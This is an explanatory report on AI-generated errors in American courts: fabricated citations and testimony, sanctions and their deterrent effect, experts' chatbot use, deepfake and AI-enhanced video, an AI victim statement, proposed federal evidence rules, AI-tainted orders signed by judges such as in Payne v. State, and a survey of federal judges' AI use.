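In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, from June 2026, both sides cited cases that do not exist. Courts rely heavily on opponents to catch each other's mistakes, which works badly when both use AI carelessly. A lawyer who has not checked their own citations is unlikely to check the other side's, and if they do, they may hesitate to accuse an opponent of the same mistake. Some judges now expect more from the other lawyers in a case. A June 2026 *ABA Journal* article, reposted by Currier, reports that more courts are criticizing "non-offending counsel", the lawyers who did not make the error.

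### Who finds the errors, and who pays

In Mata, Ayinde and Flycatcher, opposing lawyers flagged the fabricated citations. Pfefferkorn's sample also includes cases in which courts found them through their own research, but she does not report how many. Opponents have a stronger incentive than courts to check citations, and they usually read a brief first.

Proving that a decision does not exist takes longer than finding one that does. If a search for the name returns nothing, the lawyer still has to look up the volume and page, try another database and rule out a typing error or an unpublished opinion. Avianca's lawyers had to do this for seven decisions. Castel then repeated the search, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided "Varghese" checked its records for a party of that name. Castel also noted that fake citations take time from other cases and may deprive a client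 of real arguments.

Sometimes the lawyer who made the error has to reimburse the opponent. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. The same judge had already imposed case-ending sanctions over his false citations. These details closely match Flycatcher, so the fee order very probably comes from that case. The judge noted that the lawyer had given the other lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect, so even a successful claim for costs can create more work for the opponent.

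Other awards have been smaller or larger. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from the case over three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The largest sum in Vaquill's count of American lawyers is $110,204.38, in an Oregon case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. In many cases nobody is reimbursed. Avianca never asked for its costs, and a self-represented opponent may have no money to pay them. Courts generally absorb the cost of their own time. When a federal appeals court in Chicago found what one of its judges called "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations", the majority only told the lawyer to be more careful, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. The judge who had counted the errors dissented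 and wanted sanctions.

A bad correction creates more work because someone has to check the document again. In Couvrette, the lawyers deleted the invented cases but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a Delaware lawyer did much the same with invented quotations, removing the quotation marks but keeping the false claims. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. A search for case names would expose the new fakes in that brief, but not the false claims in the other two filings, where no citation or quotation remained to look up.

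### Do penalties deter?

Castel chose $5,000 because he thought it was enough to deter the two lawyers and others like them. The programmer Willison (2025) recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* that in 2023 he expected the publicity around Mata to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive.

The yearly totals seem to support him, though wider use of AI could have raised them even if penalties made each user more careful. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counted 11 American cases in the database for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to July 27. If the 2026 pace held, the year would end with about a hundred times as many cases as 2023. Shah and Levy found that the share of federal complaints with AI text, a rough measure of use, rose eighteenfold between 2023 and early 2026.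 That would leave a five- or sixfold increase in cases unexplained by the rise in use.

Better detection could account for much of that growth, since opponents and judges knew what to look for after Mata. Charlotin only began collecting cases in 2025, so he may have missed more of the early ones, and adding even a few to the starting figure of 11 would change the ratio a lot. People may also have gone from using AI for a paragraph to using it for a whole brief. The growth therefore does not show that penalties failed, though it also gives no sign that they strongly deterred people.

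Langham describes the courts' response as a crackdown, but based on her figures, a penalty seems to have become less likely once a case had entered the database.

| American cases in the database | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| Lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
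| Cases with a referral for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The mix of lawyers and self-represented litigants hardly changed, so it cannot explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still open, with a judge waiting for an explanation before deciding on a penalty, so the final shares will be higher. Still, a lawyer who read these figures in the summer of 2026 would not have concluded that a fine was likely. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, and the median, which covers both fines and fee awards, was a modest $3,000. The embarrassment may well do a lawyer more harm than the payment.

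The most severe recent penalties have mostly punished lawyers for being dishonest about false citations after filing them, as in Mata. In 2023, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer who had noticed the false citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. In Fletcher v. Experian (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in Lnu v. Blanche (2026), where it fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. Such rulings give lawyers a stronger reason to confess quickly than to check citations before filing, since a lawyer who files a fake case and promptly withdraws it may face only a warning.

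A penalty also cannot deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. Few lawyers could plausibly say that now, yet some repeat the error after a court has told them about it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had repeated the error after promising it would not happen again. In a New York appeal called LeTennier, counsel cited many of his 23 fake cases after learning of the problem, and told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that he had to pay $5,000 for this part of his conduct.

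These repeat offenders are unusual. Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers with more than one case in her sample. One of them had four cases within 30 days, and he may have written some of those filings before the first court objected. Most lawyers in her sample appear once, perhaps because being caught made them more careful, or perhaps because courts catch few of the errors.

The quarterly count has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Part of this decline is due to recording delays. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 decisions date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. By Robert's figures, about 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, although the database held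 only 719 in mid-December 2025. Late additions on that scale could erase the third quarter's decline. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200 cases, a drop that looks too large for delays alone to explain, though the newest decisions are also the most likely to be missing.

AI use does not seem to have fallen. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, since some of the newest models almost never invent a statute section, although the tests show more trouble with court decisions. Fear of sanctions may also have helped by making lawyers check more.

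Better software should reduce errors by both lawyers and self-represented litigants, whereas penalties should mainly affect lawyers, who have licenses and reputations to lose and who read about sanctions in the legal press. Courts are also gentler with people who represent themselves. In Charlotin's 50 entries from January 2026, 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants received a warning, compared with 5 of the 21 lawyers. If penalties were an important cause, the lawyers' share of cases should have shrunk. In the United States, it was 40% in 2025 and about 39% in 2026 up to early October, a figure that combines Langham's and Vaquill's counts. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster over that period, which would hide some deterrence, but the effect is unlikely to have been large.

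## Invented facts and synthetic evidence

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held defense lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt because his brief in a murder appeal described testimony that nobody had given. Aarons represented Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. The lawyer had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, presuming it would write "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

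The brief cited four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers, and attributed false testimony to three other people. It also misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which draws on the court's order, reports that Aarons admitted he had not checked the facts or the law before filing the brief. Some of the inventions could have hurt his own client, including a man's made-up testimony that Sandoval had threatened him.

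The court fined Aarons $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. The justices found he lacked remorse and concern for his client, but Aarons told Reuters he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake. A public defender took over Sandoval's appeal a week before the ruling, and the appeal was still pending when the court fined Aarons.

### Why a false fact is harder to find

A claim about a trial is harder to check than a citation to a published court decision, which anyone can look up. Someone has to compare the claim with the trial record, which often only the court and the parties have, and the transcript of a murder trial can run to thousands of pages. Legal databases don't help much, because they mainly contain decisions rather than testimony.

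How long it takes to check a brief against the transcript depends on the kind of falsehood. An invented witness is probably the easiest to expose, since a search for the name will find nothing. A false statement attributed to a real witness takes longer, because someone has to read all of that witness's testimony. A claim that no witness described the shooter's clothes takes longer still, because someone has to read the whole transcript to confirm it.

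Also, fewer people are in a position to notice invented facts. A lawyer who takes over a case on appeal may not have attended the trial, and the appeal judges did not hear the witnesses. The prosecution knows the evidence well, but it has less incentive to correct a false statement that makes the defendant look worse. Sandoval might have recognized that some of the witnesses never testified, but Aarons admitted not telling him about the errors.

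ChatGPT had a transcript to work from but may have mixed in patterns from its training. Accounts of murder trials often include an officer describing a suspect's clothing, which may be why the brief has a shooter in dark pants and a white shirt.

### Experts who used chatbots

AI output can become part of the evidence as well as the briefs. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 trust dispute in New York, a man claimed that his aunt, the trustee, had cost him money by keeping a property in the Bahamas for too long. His expert witness calculated the loss and cross-checked the figures with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The expert could not remember what he had typed into it or explain how it reached its answers.

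Judge Jonathan Schopf tried Copilot himself, asking it on three computers what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. These answers differ by only about 0.3%, but the question has one correct answer, and Copilot did not indicate which figure was closest. The missing prompt was a bigger problem, because nobody could repeat the expert's check without it.

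Schopf refused to rely on the calculations. He also found other faults in the expert's work and decided that the aunt had not breached her duties, so the damages figure did not determine who won. The ruling is better known for requiring lawyers to disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it. The court should then hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. As a trial-level decision, the ruling does not bind other judges.

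In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, a chatbot invented two of an expert's sources. A maker of political parody videos and a state legislator had challenged a law against deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes of people) in election campaigns. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had drafted parts of it with GPT-4o and had left notes to himself to add citations, which the model apparently treated as requests to supply them.

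The challengers' lawyers exposed the false references. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let Ellison file a corrected version. Hancock stood by his conclusions, which may well have been sound, but the judge found that the false references had destroyed his credibility. She wrote that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. Ellison still won this stage of the case. The same day, the judge refused to block the law, citing other reasons that included the legislator's delay in suing.

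An invented article is about as easy to expose as an invented case, because both would be public if they were real. A chatbot's calculation is harder to check if the expert has kept no record of it. Schopf's disclosure rule would help only if the expert tells the lawyer that they used a chatbot, which is why Provinzino's suggestion matters.

### Enhanced and fabricated video

Software can also alter genuine evidence. In *Washington v. Puloka*, a man charged with murder over a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle claimed self-defense. His lawyers offered a phone video of the shooting that an expert had sharpened with a commercial AI program. The prosecution's expert testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, which would mean the software had calculated roughly 15 of every 16 pixels the jury would see.

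Conventional enhancement also changes an image, such as by brightening a dark scene, but the AI program added detail that it predicted from other images. The defense could not show how the program produced that detail. If a hand is blurred in the original, the program may give it a clear shape, which could matter a great deal in a self-defense case.

In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. He found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and that the video could confuse the jury and lead to a long side dispute about the software. The ruling did not exclude the original recording. It also left open the possibility of accepting a similar tool once analysts had tested it and agreed on its use.

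Unlike in Puloka, where the judge knew that the defense had used AI, nobody disclosed its use in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute. The plaintiffs, who represented themselves, asked for a ruling without a trial and attached a video that appeared to show a witness supporting them. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was flat, that her face was blurred and had little expression, and that her movements repeated. In September 2025 she found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes and dismissed the whole case. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she suspected AI but had not proved it, and she refused in November.

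Kolakowski considered lesser penalties but decided they were too lenient for an attempt to pass off fake testimony as real. Someone can file a false citation through carelessness, but it is hard to submit a fabricated witness by accident. The dismissal also penalized the people who had filed the video, whereas in Flycatcher a client lost because of his lawyer's filings.

The Mendones video was so crude that a judge became suspicious just by watching it. Newer software makes far more convincing fakes. Even OpenAI has warned that courts may have no reliable way to detect them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

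### A dead man's statement at sentencing

An Arizona case involved a video that everyone knew was synthetic. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Before the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write her own statement, so she wrote what she thought her brother would have said. KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case over AI victim* (2026) reports that her husband made a video of an AI likeness of Pelkey delivering the words.

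The figure first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and called the video a true representation of who Pelkey had been. Horcasitas did not object. According to the Copper Courier, the family's lawyer told the press that Arizona lets victims present their statements in any digital format.

Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI" and called Pelkey's forgiveness genuine. He then imposed 10.5 years, the longest sentence available to him. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defense for 7.

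Horcasitas appealed, and on September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld his conviction but vacated the sentence and ordered a new hearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Because he had not objected at the time, he had to show a fundamental error, which is a harder test than in an ordinary appeal. The state argued that the video was reliable because the siblings were close and the video was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) adds that the state and the family pointed out that the video clearly credited the sister's work.

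The judges replied that the video presented the sister's imaginings as the victim's own thoughts. They said it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and the victim's own voice, and that no disclaimer could fix this. They did not object to the video's genuine footage of Pelkey.

Wales plans to read the same words herself at the new hearing, so the ruling changes only how she presents them. Although nobody was deceived about the technology, Lang's reaction supports the appeals court. He spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" in response to a speech that Pelkey never gave. If Wales had read the speech herself, it would have been harder to forget whose opinion it was.

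The appeal court's reasoning about the effect on the sentence is less convincing. The judges acknowledged that the record did not show precisely how the video had influenced the sentence, but they had no doubt that it played a role. The likeness spoke of forgiveness, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it ask for the maximum, yet he gave a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted. Nearly 50 people had also submitted written statements and 10 had spoken, according to *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025). The video may have made the loss more vivid to him, or he might have chosen the same sentence without it.

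### Proposed Rule 707

The judges in these cases had to apply rules written before generative AI. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting a program's output without an expert. The usual example is a facial recognition match introduced by someone who merely "pressed the button", in the words of Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Judge Jesse Furman chairs that committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

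Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring software output to meet the standards for expert testimony if the same output from a person would count as expert testimony. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

Supporters such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association say that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The defendant can't cross-examine a program, whose errors may be hidden in its code or training data. Some opponents reply that the problem has not yet appeared. One hearing witness searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example of generative AI conclusions offered without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Both sides could be right, since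 facial recognition is not generative AI and many uses of software never lead to a published decision.

Other critics objected to the proposed rule's wording. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, pointed out in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. The group also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Listing conditions for using AI output without an expert could look like permission to leave the expert out.

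In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to meet these objections. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines and requires advance notice to the other side. Ordinarily, an expert would have to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Judges would also consider whether the training data suited the people in the case and whether independent researchers had tested the system. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. This definition may still be too broad, since it fits much ordinary forecasting software.

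Rule 707 would not have changed the outcome of any of the five evidence disputes described here. Four arose in state courts, which have their own rules, though many states model theirs on the federal ones. Experts presented the evidence in Weber, Kohls and Puloka, so the courts could already test it as expert evidence. The Mendones plaintiffs presented their video as real, and Pelkey's family played theirs at a sentencing, where most evidence rules do not apply even in federal court.

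### A separate rule for deepfakes

The committee has drafted another rule, 901(c), for fake evidence that someone presents as genuine. At present, a party needs only enough proof for a reasonable jury to find a video authentic. A witness who says they recognize the people in it can be enough, even if the video is fake. Under the draft, the challenger would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could conclude that AI had fabricated the video. The other side would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

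The first step prevents lawyers from casting doubt on every recording just by saying "deepfake". But at the May meeting, a Justice Department representative objected that a very good fake might contain nothing the challenger could point to. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, answered that other signs could be enough, such as which device the file came from. That seems right for many cases, though a party who never had access to the device may struggle to get this information.

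The committee also doubts that federal courts need the rule yet. Of 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Such disputes therefore seem rare, but the survey doesn't measure how many fakes went unnoticed. Furman's report also mentions a defendant who admitted fabricating audio or video evidence that had led to another person's indictment. The fabrication came up only at the defendant's own sentencing, so no judge had to rule on whether the evidence was authentic.

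Neither rule is close to taking effect. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent Rule 707 back for more study alongside the deepfake draft, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask technical experts and lawyers whether it needs either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

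## Orders drafted by lawyers and signed by judges

In many American courts, one side's lawyer writes the ruling for the judge, so a judge who has never used a chatbot can sign a ruling that contains a chatbot's mistakes. The evidence rules govern what lawyers present as proof, not the wording of rulings.

### Why judges sign lawyers' drafts

*Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders. These proposed orders save judges time. Many state trial judges hear a large number of cases with little research help, and the lawyers already know the facts and the law in dispute.

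A judge may announce a decision at a hearing and then tell a lawyer to write it up. A lawyer may also submit a complete draft with reasons the judge has never stated. In that case, much of the reasoning comes from a lawyer whose client benefits from it.

Both practices depend on the judge reading the draft critically. But a judge who has just decided a case is likely to check mainly whether the draft matches the decision, which it can do even if every case it cites is invented. The opponent may not look closely either, because the argument seems to be over. Once the judge signs, one side's false citation becomes part of a court's ruling, and later readers have more reason to trust it. Mixon's *Citation Laundering* (2026), an article by a staff attorney at a California appeals court, is named after this process.

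### Payne v. State

In May 2019, Hannah Payne saw Kenneth Herring drive away from a minor collision near Atlanta. She chased him, blocked his vehicle and confronted him with a gun, and he died of a gunshot wound. She testified that Herring had shot himself while they struggled over the gun. A jury convicted her of murder in 2023, and she received a life sentence plus 13 years. She asked for a new trial, arguing that her lawyer should have told the jury she was making a citizen's arrest or defending other people.

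Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request. According to Justice Land's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), Leslie later acknowledged that she had used AI to draft her side's briefs and the proposed order, and that nobody had independently verified the citations. Judge Jewel Scott signed an order denying a new trial on September 12, 2025. Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* reports that Leslie's draft was 37 pages long and the signed order was 33, but that both had the same number of citations. If Scott or her staff shortened the draft, they apparently removed none of the false cases.

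Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, which heard the case on March 18, 2026. After both sides had finished their arguments, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the order cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the points they were cited for, and that three of its quotations were invented. Leslie replied that she had prepared an order but that it had been revised. Peterson pointed out that the nonexistent cases were also in her own brief. Her superior, District Attorney Tasha Mosley, later told the television station WSB-TV that the order had not been revised.

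Payne's appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, apologized to the justices for missing the errors and said he sometimes does not read all the cases his opponent cites. The case had a life sentence at stake, and the false citations had been in a signed ruling for six months before anyone pointed them out.

The court gave the prosecution 10 days to explain. The justices had listed nine bad citations in the order, and Leslie identified 12 more in her trial court briefs. The justices then found at least one that she had missed. In total, the trial court papers contained at least 22 bad citations. At least 11 of them were in Scott's signed order, including two of those found later. Leslie also withdrew nine citations from the brief she had filed with the Supreme Court.

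On May 5, 2026, the court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months. To return, she must complete 12 extra hours of legal education, partly on the proper use of AI, and then ask the court to reinstate her. The justices vacated Scott's order and told the trial court to issue a new one that contains no false citations and is not prepared by either side's lawyer. They did not decide whether Payne deserves a new trial.

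All the justices agreed on these steps, but two objected to the majority's admonishment of the district attorney's office. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, wrote that a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff, and that Mosley had already apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised new safeguards. The majority answered that it was admonishing the office rather than Mosley personally, because Leslie had filed the documents on the office's behalf.

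The admonishment carried no penalty, so this dispute had little practical effect. However, the office's own safeguards may have been weak. Mosley told WSB-TV that the office had a clear policy against using AI, but in her letter to the court she promised to expand the office's internet and social media policies "to specifically address" AI. This suggests that the existing rule was vague or perhaps unwritten.

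The opinion is much milder toward the judge. It encourages trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that a lawyer may have used AI to write them, and it leaves any discipline to other bodies. A month before the hearing, Peterson had said in a speech that lawyers' false citations do little harm as long as judges read the cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026) says the trial judge apparently did not do so when Payne asked for a new trial.

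### Two other Georgia orders

Georgia's Court of Appeals had already dealt with this problem in a divorce case. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, who had moved to Texas, by publishing a notice. Courts allow this only if a diligent search has failed to find the other spouse. When Shahid learned of the divorce, she asked the court to reopen it, arguing that Esaam had not searched properly. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two invented cases. Judge Watkins wrote in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) that the order appeared to have been drafted by the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The appeals court made no finding about who had put the invented cases in the order, and could only speculate that AI had produced the false citations in Lynch's appeal brief.

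Shahid's lawyer pointed out the invented cases on appeal. Lynch did not address the point, and of the 15 citations in her own brief, seven were to cases that did not exist and four were to real but irrelevant ones. She cited one of the invented cases to support her request that Shahid pay her client's legal fees. The court ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500, the largest fine it could impose.

Shahid had no transcript of the trial court hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, which would have made her appeal very hard to win. The appeals judges held that the fake cases overcame this presumption. They vacated the order because they could not meaningfully review it and required a new hearing.

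On June 10, 2026, five weeks after Payne, the same appeals court found another faulty order in Henry County Schools v. Grant. Black former principals had brought three race discrimination suits against a school district, and their lawyers had drafted the trial court's order. According to the passage quoted in Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, the order misquoted cases, relied on at least one hallucinated case, ignored binding Georgia precedent and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. The judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had not noticed any of these errors.

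This time the appeals court reversed the ruling, rather than only asking for a cleaner order, and held that the district was immune from some of the claims (Elletson, *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*, 2026). Immunity is largely a legal question, so the judges could probably answer it without new evidence.

### Torres and the dog

In California, an order that cited invented cases survived an appeal. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer that custody decisions depend on the emotional well-being and stability of the people involved, and cited two cases, "Marriage of Twigg" and "Marriage of Teegarden". Twigg does not exist. The real Teegarden case has a different citation and concerns financial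 support for a sick husband.

According to the California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026), Munoz cited Twigg in a sworn declaration, and Torres's reply did not question it. After a hearing in September 2024, a court commissioner acting as judge denied Torres custody and visits and told his lawyer to write the formal order. The lawyer's draft included both cases as authorities the court had noted, and the commissioner approved it as matching her oral ruling.

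Torres appealed, and Bonar cited the two cases again. When Torres's lawyer finally objected that they were invented, Bonar called the accusation baseless and supplied a decision date and further publication details for Twigg, which were also false. She did not admit that Twigg was nonexistent until the appeals court ordered her to produce a copy. She said she had assumed the citations in the trial court's record "had already been vetted".

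Munoz said she had found Twigg in a Reddit article about pet custody by a blogger using the name Sassafras Patterdale. It is unknown whether the blogger had used AI. Bonar conceded that some of the false information she supplied may have come from AI tools, and the court fined her $5,000.

The appeals court agreed with Torres that the order was defective but upheld it anyway. It held that he had forfeited the right to raise his objection on appeal because his own lawyer had written the order and had not warned the commissioner about the cases. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture but refused, since doing so would excuse the lawyer's failure to check the citations.

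Torres's lawyer may have had a better excuse than the ruling suggests. A lawyer who writes up a hearing is supposed to record what the judge decided, and the commissioner may have mentioned the two cases aloud, though there is no transcript to check. Even then, the lawyer could have looked up the cases and told the commissioner that they were fake.

### Whether a faulty order can stand

The courts agree more than these outcomes suggest. The California judges cited Shahid with approval and held that a court abuses its discretion when it relies in material part on invented cases. The courts disagree about whether the losing side then gets a new ruling.

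| Case | Who wrote the faulty text | When the losing side objected | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid | Apparently the winner's lawyer | On appeal | Vacated, with a new hearing |
| Torres | The loser's lawyer | On appeal | Upheld |
| Payne | The winner's lawyer | Never; the justices raised it | Vacated, with a new order that neither side may draft |
| H. C. v. Contreras | The winner's lawyer, in a brief that the judge copied | Before the ruling | Reversed, with a new judge |

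The best argument for vacating such an order is that appeal judges' deference to a trial judge makes sense only if that judge did the work of deciding the case. Invented cases in a signed order are strong evidence that the judge did not look them up, and they cast doubt on how carefully the judge read the rest. If the appeals court upholds the order because the outcome looks right, it has to supply reasons the trial judge never gave, often about evidence it did not hear. The losing side then never gets a decision under real law from the judge who was supposed to make it. Upholding the order can also let the winner keep what their lawyer obtained with fake precedents.

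On the other hand, appeals courts generally review the result rather than every reason given for it. If real law clearly leads to the same result, a new order takes both sides time and money and changes little except the citations. The winning party may be blameless, and in a family dispute the delay can do harm.

The rule about objections is meant to stop a lawyer who notices a fake case in a draft from keeping quiet, waiting for the ruling, and using the fake to overturn it if the client loses. An early objection also lets the judge fix the order before signing it. The California judges were confident that a timely objection would have avoided the error in Torres.

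The argument that an order should stand because its result was right works best for purely legal questions, which an appeals court can answer itself, as the Georgia judges did for the school district. It is much weaker when the trial judge had to weigh testimony or exercise discretion. None of these courts upheld an order on this ground. In Torres, the judges accepted that the commissioner could have reached the same result using real law, but still treated her reliance on fake cases as an error.

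Forfeiture is a convincing reason when the side that complains wrote the order, but it would be a harsh rule if silence alone were enough. Fleischman did not notice the false citations in Payne, so under a strict version his client could have been denied a proper ruling on a life sentence because Fleischman had not read the prosecution's cases. The Georgia justices vacated the order without discussing forfeiture. The California judges called the circumstances in Torres "highly unusual" and relied on what Torres's lawyer wrote as well as on her silence, so Payne may not have lost there. Still, the result in Torres is awkward because Munoz kept her victory even though her side introduced the invented cases.

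An early objection made a clear difference in the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), although it did not stop the trial judge from repeating part of a flawed brief. A mother had asked for a protective order for her son against his father. The father's closing brief cited an invented case and misstated the legal definition of abuse, and the mother's lawyer promptly told the judge about both errors. The judge still ruled for the father, and her decision matched part of his brief almost word for word. She had changed "Bethany", the mother's name, to "Mother", but the text had the same missing space after a section symbol.

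The judge's misstatement of the law may have mattered more than the fake case. The judge wrote that abuse must put a person in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, but that is only one of four kinds of abuse under the statute. Another is intentionally causing bodily injury, and the mother had alleged that the father hit the boy. In May 2026 the appeals court reversed the decision and sent the case to a different judge. In October 2026 a federal appeals court also reassigned a case, because of a judge's own faulty orders (Robinson, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, 2026).

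Payne's request goes back to the trial court, which may well deny it again, this time with genuine citations. The ban on drafts from either side makes it more likely that the court will do its own legal analysis. But it does not prevent a judge from copying a party's brief, as in Contreras, or a law clerk from asking a chatbot for help.

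## Legal research by judges and their staff

Judges and their clerks both ask chatbots for help. The best figures come from the Northwestern University survey of federal judges, which *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) describes in full.

### What federal judges reported

The researchers emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. In all, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents.

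Very few judges reported delegating more than that to AI. Two (1.8%) had used it to draft documents filed in a case, such as orders, and two said they used it to "make decisions". The survey did not ask what kind of decisions, so they could be anything from rulings to hearing dates. With so few judges, the true shares could easily be several times higher or lower.

"Legal research" can mean asking a search tool for decisions on a point, or asking a chatbot what the law is and getting an answer that already favors one side. Of the judges who replied, 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% had used ChatGPT, in both cases mostly once a month or less. One judge consults AI "like a treatise" before starting the research. Another asks it only broad questions, to find relevant precedents.

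The margin of error is 9 percentage points either way for a result near 50%, so the range for the 61.6% result is roughly 53% to 70%. This range accounts only for random sampling error. The 390 judges who did not answer may also differ from those who did, which could bias the result in either direction. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, while some who use it may have preferred not to admit it in the year that two federal judges withdrew orders containing AI errors. One respondent wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they had published an opinion with hallucinated citations.

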